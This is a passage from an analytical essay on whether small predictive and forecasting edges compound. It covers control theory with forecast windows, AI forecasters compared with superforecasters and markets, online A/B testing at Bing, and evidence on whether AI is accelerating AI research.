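where w₀ is the push during the current step, w₁ the push during the next one, and so on. A push of 10 metres in the current step calls for a correction of 6.2 metres. If the same push is one step away, the helmsman should correct by 2.4 metres now, and if it is five steps away, by only 5 centimetres. That is less than 1 per cent of the correction for an immediate push. Distant pushes matter so little because the best steering removes 61.8 per cent of any deviation at every step, so there will be time to deal with them later.

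If the pushes are independent and random, with an average of zero and a variance of 1, the formula of Yu and colleagues gives these costs:

| Pushes known in advance | Average cost per step | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.618 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.618 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.472 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.451 | 99.7% |
| All | 0.447 | 100% |

Much longer tasks need only slightly longer forecasts. A helmsman who sees four steps ahead on a voyage of a thousand steps, or eight steps ahead on a voyage of a million, can keep the total penalty less than 1 above that of a helmsman who knows every future push. Yu and colleagues prove that the required window grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, even if an opponent chooses the pushes to do as much damage as possible.

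These results support part of the compounding thesis, since a controller with a very short view can do almost as well as one with a full view. But they also mean that looking slightly further ahead than a rival helps little once the rival looks a few steps ahead. On the boat, knowing four pushes in advance instead of three would cut the cost by less than 1 per cent.

The window is also short only because the penalty for steering is small. If the penalty were 100 times as large, the best helmsman would remove only 9.5 per cent of a deviation at each step, and a push five steps away would get 61 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. The weight would take about 46 steps to fall to 1 per cent. An organisation that is slow or expensive to turn has to look much further ahead. If each step takes a month, 46 steps is almost four years.

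### Forecasts with errors

Real forecasts are less accurate further ahead, so using distant ones can make decisions worse. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information*, derive a rule for how far ahead to look. Under this rule, the boat's helmsman would ignore any forecast whose error could exceed about 45 per cent of the push itself. The rule minimises a guaranteed limit on how badly the helmsman can do, so it may be too cautious in ordinary conditions.

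Experiments show the same trade-off. In *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025), a window of 10 steps was too short for good control. When forecast errors were large, a window of 20 steps worked best, and windows of 30 to 100 steps performed worse.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, extend the theory to nonlinear systems and to limits on what the controller may do, provided that forecast errors are small enough. They argue that a controller close to the ideal path makes only small mistakes, so it stays close. *Regret of H∞ Preview Controllers* (2026) finds that controllers designed for the worst case also lose less as their forecasts lengthen.

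Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024), in *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information*, consider problems with separate states and random outcomes, such as assigning jobs to computer servers. With exact forecasts of the odds and rewards for the next k steps, the total loss over T steps is at most

T × D × γ^(k/J), with k/J rounded down.

D measures how long it takes to reach the best state from any other. The numbers γ (below 1) and J describe how quickly the effects of a mistake fade. If γ is one half and J is 5, forecasting five more steps ahead halves the limit on the loss. In a simulation with three servers of very different speeds, forecasts of eight steps or more beat two standard rules for assigning jobs.

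The theorem applies only when the effects of mistakes fade. Any two decision makers, wherever they start and whatever they do, must have some chance of reaching the same state within J steps. Many important decisions in business and politics don't meet this condition.

### Investments that pay late

Suppose option A gains 1 at every step, while option B loses 1 at each of the first five steps and gains 3 at every later step, like a factory that takes five months to build. The table shows the running totals.

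| Steps | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 13 |
| 100 | 100 | 280 |

An adviser that looks ten steps ahead or fewer never has a reason to prefer B. Replanning at every step doesn't help, because the choice looks the same each time. After 100 steps, a client who follows this advice has 100 instead of 280, although every recommendation was correct within the adviser's horizon.

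In the boat example, most of the benefit of looking ahead came from the first step. Here, looking up to ten steps ahead adds nothing, and the eleventh step adds 180. A rival who sees one step further could therefore win by a wide margin, but only if that step reveals the payoff.

### Estimating what a position is worth

A short-sighted adviser can still choose B if it has a good estimate of what each position will be worth later. Suppose it looks only one step ahead, but values the resulting position at what the client would earn by repeating the same option for the remaining 99 steps. Option A gives 1 now and a position worth 99. Option B loses 1 now but gives a position worth 281, so the adviser picks B, and would do so even if its estimate of B's position were 60 per cent too low.

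Looking one step ahead is generally as good as looking ahead forever if the estimate of long-run value is exactly right, as Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*. If the estimate is only roughly right, planning a few more steps ahead can correct many of its errors.

No chess program can search every line of play to the end of the game, so *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) proposed a formula for scoring the position where the search stops. The formula mostly counts pieces, with a queen worth nine pawns.

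A crude score leaves a weakness called the horizon effect. A program that is about to lose its queen may give up a pawn to delay the loss by a few moves. If the delay pushes the loss beyond the last move it examines, the program counts the queen as saved, although it will now lose the pawn as well as the queen. Human players used to beat computers by building up advantages too slowly for the search to detect. An adviser that looked a fixed distance ahead would have the same problem with any rival who knew that distance.

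Better estimates have largely replaced Shannon's formula. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, has the same basic design as receding-horizon control. AlphaZero searches a limited number of moves ahead, then uses a neural network to evaluate the resulting position. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a neural network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to imitate the evaluations of a strong program that searches ahead. The network reached grandmaster strength without doing any search itself.

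A value estimate is therefore a form of foresight, because someone has to work out in advance which positions lead to good results. Ruoss and colleagues' network can avoid searching during a game only because another program searched beforehand. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, also learned from the value estimates of an earlier version of itself. Learning these estimates is easy in chess because a computer can play millions of complete games. Nobody can replay a merger or a war that way, so estimates of long-run value in business and war will be much less reliable.

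A crude estimate of each action's value is sometimes enough to choose well. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, analysed 155 simple environments used to test learning programs, including 67 based on Atari games. They valued each action by the average result of taking it and then acting at random. In about two thirds of the environments, always choosing the highest-valued action was the best possible strategy. This suggests that many tasks need less planning than one might expect. But the values included results up to the end of the task, as many as 200 steps away, so the method still took distant results into account. The environments also contain no chance events and no rivals who adapt.

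### Choices that nobody can undo

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a forecast of any fixed length doesn't help. A decision maker has to choose one of two rooms at the start and can never leave it. After the forecast window ends, one room gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives nothing, so the decision maker can only guess. With a forecast of 10 steps and a task of 1,000, the average loss is about 495, half the better room's total reward. A value estimate can't help either, because nothing at the start distinguishes the rooms.

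If the decision maker could wait outside for a few steps, the forecast would reach the first payments and the problem would disappear. An adviser with a short horizon should therefore put a high value on keeping options open. Keeping them open is harder in a race, where a rival may take the better room while the decision maker waits.

A series of small choices can also become hard to undo. Suppose a company's supplier is as good as any other. Each month the company stays, its staff and software adapt further to the supplier, and the cost of leaving grows by 1. After 24 months, a better supplier appears that would be worth an extra 2 a month. An adviser that looks ten months ahead compares a gain of 20 with a cost of 24 and recommends staying. Because the cost keeps growing, the adviser will never recommend the switch, even though switching at month 24 would have paid for itself in 12 months.

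### Small gains until a disaster

A strategy can also look excellent at every step and still end in disaster. Hamze and colleagues tested controllers for a self-driving truck on a simulated three-lane motorway. A controller that planned one step ahead kept to its target speed of 25 metres per second and crashed in 86 of 100 runs. When the truck approached a slower vehicle, braking scored poorly and the collision was still more than one step away. By the time the collision was within the controller's planning range, the gap was too small to avoid it.

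Adding a second step of planning, which gave the controller about 0.4 seconds of preview, eliminated the crashes. Keeping the one-step plan and adding a learned estimate of long-run cost, which counted closeness to a slow vehicle as a danger in itself, also eliminated them. A cruder estimate, which simulated ten further steps with a simple model of how people drive, still led to crashes in 39 runs when combined with one-step planning. Looking further ahead with this poor model did not help, as simulating 20 further steps led to crashes in 43 runs.

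The truck's own actions created the danger. In other cases, such as selling insurance against market crashes, the danger is always present but losses are rare. Consider an investment that gains 0.1 per cent a day but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of losing 90 per cent of its value. It makes money on average, and a Kelly bettor would put about 11 per cent of their wealth into it. But there is a 78 per cent chance that the first year of 252 trading days passes without a loss, and an adviser with only that year's data might recommend investing everything. After ten years, a typical investor who followed that advice would have about an eighth of their original money.

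A longer horizon would not have helped this investor. The disaster is as likely tomorrow as on any other day, so an adviser that knew the odds could warn about it with a one-day forecast. Learning the odds is the difficult part, because an observer needs about 3,000 trading days, or 12 years, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one such loss. A firm that makes more trades per day can test an ordinary edge sooner, but it won't see financial crises more often. Long-Term Capital Management had four good years before the crisis that destroyed it.

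A realistic simulator can provide more disasters to learn from, but rare events still make testing slow. Hamze and colleagues first scored each version of their learned driver on ten test runs. The scores depended heavily on whether a rare collision occurred, so they retested the ten best versions on 500 runs each before choosing one.

### The time it takes to act on advice

Chaos and forecast errors limit how far ahead an adviser can usefully look. But the adviser must also look far enough ahead for somebody to act on a forecast before the opportunity has gone.

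Suppose the edge from a single forecast halves every h seconds, as prices adjust or rivals react, and people take d seconds to act on it. The share of the edge that remains is

2^(−d/h).

The table applies this to a computer that acts within a thousandth of a second, a person who takes 10 seconds to read a recommendation and press a button, and a committee that takes a day.

| Time for the edge to halve | Computer | Person | Committee |
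|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 minute | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| 1 day | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 98% |

As with edge decay, profits fall faster than the edge does. A trader at capacity who waits one half-life (the time the edge takes to halve) before acting keeps only an eighth of the profit. Keeping 90 per cent requires acting within about 5 per cent of the half-life, so a trader who takes ten minutes to decide needs an edge with a half-life of more than three hours.

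Delay also makes a system harder to control. If the helmsman learns the boat's position one step late, the average cost per step rises from 1.618 to 2.618, so one step of delay raises it by as much as the first step of foresight lowers it. Yu and colleagues show that if deviations grow by themselves, as a fire does, the cost can rise exponentially with the delay. In their experiments, each step of exact forecast cancelled one step of delay. An adviser whose clients take a day to act can therefore still be useful if it forecasts the situation they will face tomorrow, which requires a horizon longer than their delay.

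An adviser that cannot act cannot exploit the fastest edges. The races on the London Stock Exchange were over long before anybody could have read a recommendation. Medallion's holding periods of a day or more would leave time for a person to approve any single trade, but the number of trades would still be a problem. A person who spends ten minutes on each recommendation can review 48 in an eight-hour day, or about 12,000 a year. That would be enough for the bettor in the earlier examples, who makes 10,000 bets a year, but Virtu made millions of trades a day. An owner who wants to trade at that rate has to let the system place its own orders instead of only giving advice.

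## Whether AI's advantage lies in short-term prediction

People who act on advice are too slow to use the shortest-term predictive advantages, and chaos rules out advantages in the most distant predictions. In 2022 Barak and Edelman argued that AI would beat people by a wide margin on short-term work, but by little or nothing on long-term strategy. If they are right, an AI adviser offers mostly short-term advantages, and its owner's power depends on whether those advantages compound. Forecasting contests held since then allow a partial test of their argument.

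### The argument from horizons

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits. Choosing shares to hold for a week counts, and so does designing a bridge, because engineers can check the design before anyone builds it. Raising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

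They argued that the skill needed to make the best possible forecast rises with the forecast horizon, but only until a simple rule, such as predicting the average weather for the time of year, does just as well. Extra intelligence therefore helps most with questions that are neither easy nor hopeless, which the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock calls the Goldilocks zone.

Barak and Edelman imagine two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. An AI adviser can justify each recommendation by its measurable effect, such as the market share gained by selling a product at a loss. To outperform the human, an AI chief executive would need strategies too complicated to justify this way, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works for a different reason after each possible reply. The owners would have to follow such a strategy blindly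 for years. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too unpredictable for such plans to help much, so the human chief executive should be able to keep up.

They add that long-term skill is hard to train. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete 37 per cent of its attempts at a 100-step task but only about one in 23,000 at a 1,000-step task, so it will have almost no successes to learn from on the longer task.

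### What executives' test scores can show

Barak and Edelman also looked at whether the people who make long-term decisions are unusually intelligent. They used figures from Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
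| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

The heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

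Paul Christiano agreed that short, well-defined tasks would probably be AI's comparative advantage, but he thought these scores were almost worthless as evidence. Executives also need experience and abilities that the tests don't measure, and companies don't always choose the best candidate.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that success as a chief executive depends equally on sixteen unrelated qualities, including the ability the tests measure, and that companies pick the best one in a thousand people. The average executive will then be about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in each quality, almost exactly the score of the large-company executives. More of any one quality would still make an executive better. But in this example test ability accounts for only a sixteenth of the variation in people's fitness for the job, which gives Barak and Edelman some support.

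Edelman conceded that the argument about executives might be the weakest in the essay, because good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term strategy is very hard to find. He added that even if more intelligent executives would do better, short-term AI tools might give ordinary ones the same benefit.

Another objection was that we can learn little about abilities far beyond the human range from differences between humans. If people predicted next week's weather by looking at the sky, the cleverest would probably do little better than the rest, but a computer model of the atmosphere does far better than any of them. Barak accepted that much greater intelligence might change things but saw no evidence that it would.

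One reader argued that chaos matters less for wealth and technology, which have kept growing instead of fluctuating around a fixed average. Barak replied that a simple rule captures the predictable part of such a trend and that the rest is noise. The advice to start saving early fits his reply, since it works over decades and takes little skill to give.

Christiano's most important reply was that most long-range planning is short-horizon thinking about long-range questions. Someone deciding whether to build a factory can spend an afternoon comparing costs, looking up similar projects and finding the plan's weakest assumption. If an AI system did each of these things better than a person, it would produce a better plan, even though neither could foresee the next ten years. He allowed that some of the work, such as coming to understand a field deeply, may take a long time.

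If he is right, skill at short tasks carries over to long-range decisions up to the point where nobody can improve on a simple rule. The remaining disagreement is about how close people already are to that limit. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, think people are very close in some fields. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

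### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI and human forecasters in an ongoing test called ForecastBench. Half the questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances, and half concern data series such as share prices. The human standard is set by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The test uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

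In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms.

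The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the newer systems are no longer competing against live forecasters. The comparison also leaves out the most distant events, whose questions have not yet resolved. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line*, using the benchmark's data, that only 57 of the 90 platform questions the superforecasters answered had resolved by August 2026.

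The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the first problem by holding new contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 20 points per question behind the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points behind in spring 2026, and 0.26 points behind that summer. The summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. These contests are better evidence than tests on past events, where, as *AI forecasting in 2026* warns, information about the outcome can leak to the models.

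Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. A bot was leading the summer competition on 20 August, and bots held five of the top ten places, as de Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He works with Preseen, which makes one of the competing systems.

AI forecasters have therefore roughly caught up with the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. It is too early to tell whether progress will stop there, as Kapoor and Narayanan predict. The bots' small gain between spring and summer fits that prediction but could easily be due to chance.

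### Matching people without beating the price

To have an edge in a market, a forecaster has to be more accurate than the market price, and very few forecasters on ForecastBench seem to be. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts, nearly all from AI systems, with the prices on the prediction platforms. After correcting for the number of comparisons, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price.

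The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI systems, because the benchmark uses the price on the day forecasts are due, while the instructions give forecasters a price from ten days earlier. Even so, many systems would have scored higher by repeating the older price. On the benchmark's index, a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 50. The institute's basic AI models score about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying that price would score 70.9. Much of an AI system's apparent forecasting skill can therefore come from the people whose bets set the price.

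### Accuracy at different horizons

These scores combine questions with different horizons. Studies that separate the horizons mostly compare AI with market prices or other models, and their results vary by field.

Electricity forecasting fits Barak and Edelman's curve best. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) tests models trained on large collections of time series. The best of them forecast solar and wind power an hour ahead with errors little more than half as large as those of more traditional neural networks. The gap was noticeably smaller for forecasts a day ahead.

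In one test on prediction markets, AI's advantage was in longer-term prediction. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave language models news reports and current prices for events on the prediction market Kalshi. Several leading models were more accurate than the market well before an event, but the market overtook them as the event approached because traders reacted faster to news. The models all used the same search results, so a system with a faster news feed might have kept up for longer.

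A short horizon doesn't help AI much against well-informed professionals either. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compares AI estimates of economic statistics, made the day before their release, with Bloomberg's consensus forecast. The best model was about as accurate as the consensus, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than a standard statistical formula.

For share prices, whether AI predicts better on short or long horizons depends on the model. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) describes two language models trained for the task. The larger one scored 56.4 on short horizons and 52.3 on long ones, while GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model, scored 48.9 and 57.4. Specialised training seems to have helped most on short horizons.

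AI's advantage seems to depend on its competitors at least as much as on how far ahead it predicts. The best models in the electricity study only had to beat other software, whereas the language models were up against traders and professional economists who had already used most of the information the models could find.

Evidence about forecasts many years ahead is scarce because most of the outcomes are still unknown. Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They put the chance at 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster put it at 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody can check the forecasts until 2040. We would also expect the forecasts to agree if AI had little advantage over humans that far ahead.

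Some events are hard to forecast even a few months ahead. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem by the end of the year, but AI has since solved one of these famous open problems in mathematics.

### Betting on the forecasts

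Yang and colleagues also simulated betting on their models' forecasts for 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sport. For every possible outcome, they bet $1 on whichever side looked cheaper given the model's forecast. The best model, GPT-5, got back an average of 94 cents per dollar, with a margin of error of about 4 cents. Bets based on the market's own probabilities returned 90 cents. GPT-5's forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, but that was not enough to make a profit.

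This betting rule never declines a bet, so a sensible trader would have done better. Suppose a model gives an event a 55 per cent chance, a bet on it costs 56 cents and a bet against it costs 46 cents. By the model's own estimate, both bets lose money on average, but the rule still requires one of them. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models had no edge on the questions where their forecasts differed most from the price.

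Traders using real money report much better results. The founder of Preseen told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, a 57,000-fold gain that required the money to double about every two weeks. Another seven months at that rate would have produced more than $100 billion. He said he could not repeat the gain because his system had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar systems were competing for the rest. If his account is accurate, his money compounded very quickly but ran into limited capacity and competition within a year. Theory also predicts that profits shrink as the number of AI traders grows, at least for traders with no private information.

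The system's advantage over a skilled human bettor may have come more from the number of bets it made than from their accuracy. Astral Codex Ten explains that a person can take hours to find a mispriced bet and work out the odds, and can then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week. With equal skill and independent bets, a bot making 500 bets a week would have ten times the information ratio of a person making five.

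Cost and delay still limit which bets are worth making. The forecast about colds, from a company called FutureSearch, took five minutes and cost $8. A bet with an edge of 2 per cent has to be larger than $400 to cover that cost, and a five-minute forecast is too slow to exploit an edge that disappears within seconds. FutureSearch also claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 per cent with a portfolio hedged against general market moves. That would be an impressive edge if it lasted, but outsiders cannot tell it from luck without knowing the period, the number of trades and the volatility.

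### Long tasks and distant events

When Barak and Edelman wrote their essay, AI could not yet replace human software engineers. AI agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI can therefore carry out much longer tasks than it could in 2022, but this doesn't show that it can predict more distant events. A programmer can spend a week on a tool without forecasting anything about next year, and can test it as soon as it is finished. Barak and Edelman would count that as short-term work.

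Testing along the way makes long tasks much easier. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 13 per cent chance of finishing a 200-step project without a mistake. If tests catch 95 per cent of the mistakes and the agent corrects them, its chance of finishing with no uncorrected mistakes is about 90 per cent. Intermediate tests also weaken the argument about training, because a system can learn from its success at each stage instead of waiting for the final result. In the 2022 discussion, Barak predicted that AI would handle long tasks this way, as a self-driving car could cross the United States by completing one short stretch after another.

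Long-range prediction matters again when someone has to decide which tasks are worth doing. An agent might be able to build either of two products in a week, but which is better depends on what customers and competitors do over the following years, and no test can settle that in advance. A receding-horizon planner faces the same difficulty when it estimates the value of the position it will reach at the end of its horizon.

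An adviser also has to make conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the client takes a particular action. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasts. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

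Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to bad advice. Companies that cut prices may tend to lose money the following year, but perhaps they cut prices because their sales were already falling. A client deciding whether to cut prices needs to know what the cut itself would cause. Alexander describes one possible method, which is to forecast every combination of the relevant factors and compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a team of people to forecast but manageable for AI.

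No study has measured how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI's causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

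## Whether edges compound outside financial markets

Business, research, politics and war differ from markets in ways that affect compounding, however good the adviser's forecasts are. Small edges compound in trading, at least for a while, because:

- traders make many nearly independent bets, so luck averages out;
- results are quick and clear, so a trader can soon drop a method that doesn't work;
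- traders can stake their winnings on the next bet;
- opponents keep playing, even though they lose on average;
- there is room to grow, until the trader's own orders move prices too much.

The table shows roughly how far four other fields meet these conditions.

| Condition | Online business | AI research | Elections | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent bets | Yes, thousands of tests a year | Many small experiments, few large training runs | No | No |
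| Quick, clear results | Usually | Usually, on small models | Only on election day | Rarely |
| Restaking | Yes | Yes | Partly, through office and donors | Partly, but victories also cost lives and money |
| Opponents keep playing | Rivals run tests too | Nobody has to lose | Yes, but they adapt | They can avoid battle |
| Room to grow | As far as the market allows | Unknown | Little, once in office | Until other states resist |

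### Online experiments at Bing

Online businesses come closest to trading firms. In an A/B test, a company shows a changed page to one random group of users and the old page to another, then compares how they behave. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a few others each run more than 10,000 such tests a year. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was already running more than 200 experiments at once by 2013, according to *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013). The number rose sharply after Bing made it possible for the same user to take part in several tests at the same time.

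At Google and Bing, only about 10 to 20 per cent of experiments have positive results, and most changes affect how much people use a page by less than 1 per cent. Yet Bing found dozens of improvements a month that together raised its revenue per search by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If it adopted 300 improvements a year, each would need to add only 0.03 to 0.07 per cent on average. If revenue per search kept growing by 10 to 25 per cent a year, it would be 2.6 to 9.3 times as high after ten years.

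Bing needed little foresight to gain from testing. Managers left its best revenue idea, a new way of displaying advert headlines, untested for more than six months because they thought it unimportant. When an engineer tested it, revenue rose by 12 per cent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. An adviser that predicted which ideas would work could still help, because doubling the share of good ideas doubles the gain from the same number of tests.

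Companies that test this much also tend to overestimate their gains, because luck has usually inflated the results of the changes that look best. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 150 raise revenue by 0.5 per cent and the rest do nothing. Each test has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and the company adopts any change that seems to add more than 1 per cent. It will adopt about 43 changes, 19 of them useless. Their measured gains will add up to about 53 per cent, but the true gain will be about 12 per cent.

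Repeating the tests exposes most of the exaggeration, because the luck in the first results doesn't carry over to the second. Kohavi and Thomke recommend this for surprising results. When slightly darker text colours seemed to help people search faster, Bing reran the test on 32 million users and got similar results. It estimated that the colours would add more than $10 million a year.

Choosing what to measure is a more serious problem. Worse search results make people search again and click on more adverts, so searches and revenue both rise until users leave for another search engine. Bing's managers therefore aimed for fewer searches per task and more tasks per user. This is the same problem as estimating the value of a chess position, because a short test can guide a long-term strategy only if the company knows which short-term results lead to long-term success.

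Bing's share of American searches on personal computers rose from 8 per cent in 2009 to 23 per cent by 2017. Kohavi and Thomke give most of the credit to the hundreds of small changes Microsoft made to Bing each month. Kohavi ran Microsoft's experiments, so he had a reason to rate them highly, and Microsoft could also promote Bing through Windows. Even if Kohavi and Thomke are right, eight years of compounding left Bing with less than a quarter of the market. Google was running thousands of tests too, and improving at the same rate as a rival gives a company no advantage over it.

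### AI research

An AI laboratory that finds a way to train the same model with 1 per cent less computing power takes nothing from anyone. It can reuse the method without making it less effective, whereas a trader who keeps using a forecast moves the price and so reduces the profit from it. The laboratory can also combine the saving with earlier ones. If the savings multiply, 178 improvements of 1 per cent each cut the computing power a model needs to about a sixth.

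Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that it grows about sixfold a year (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025). They placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks. Their estimate is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

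Better data may matter more than better models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was only about 1.9-fold a year, but the experiment covered only small models and the first stage of training.

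At these rates, a slightly better laboratory pulls ahead only slowly. If one improves its efficiency sixfold a year and another fivefold, the slower one will be about four months behind after three years. A lead of that size could matter a great deal if the last few months were decisive, but otherwise the rival can catch up by copying methods, hiring staff or buying more computers.

The lead could grow much faster if AI also speeds up research. At sixfold growth a year, efficiency doubles about every 4.6 months. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the doubling time would shrink towards zero within four years if no other limit intervened. If each took 10 per cent more time, because new ideas were getting harder to find, there would be about nine doublings in five years, compared with thirteen at a constant pace. The *Notes* of METR, an organisation that evaluates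 AI systems, lists a July 2026 discussion by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of a formal model of whether such feedback could sustain itself.

The evidence so far is mixed. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some of the work. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also reports that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

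Both statements could be true. If research is getting harder, a laboratory may need AI's help just to keep up its old pace. A project also speeds up less than its programming does. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. METR (2026) cites researchers' own estimates that AI makes them two to four times as productive, but advises great caution about such figures.

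OpenAI's data are the best evidence of a speed-up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on code from the company's own codebase. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend with one bend to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

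In the coin market, the wealth ratio between two traders grows at a rate equal to the difference between their relative entropies. The difference in loss between two language models is the same quantity if the loss uses natural logarithms. If a model with a year's progress at the recent pace were used to bet against its predecessor on each next token (a word or part of one), its relative wealth would double every four or five tokens. But nobody offers such bets, so a laboratory has to turn better prediction into something people will pay for.

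AI's help with research is only one possible cause of the bend. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits that explanation. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might come from the way OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

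Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but neither has doubled again. If AI's help with coding caused Anthropic's speedup, something else must have caused OpenAI's, because coding agents were not yet good enough in 2024.

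AI progress has clearly sped up, but a single jump doesn't establish that each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it does, progress should keep accelerating, which it should not do if the jump came from catching up on a backlog. Pretraining loss alone may not be enough to distinguish the two, since Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code.

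Rules could also stop the compounding before the opportunities run out, as in India's options market. Pachocki proposes that laboratories adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's Kaplan is eager to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss. He writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

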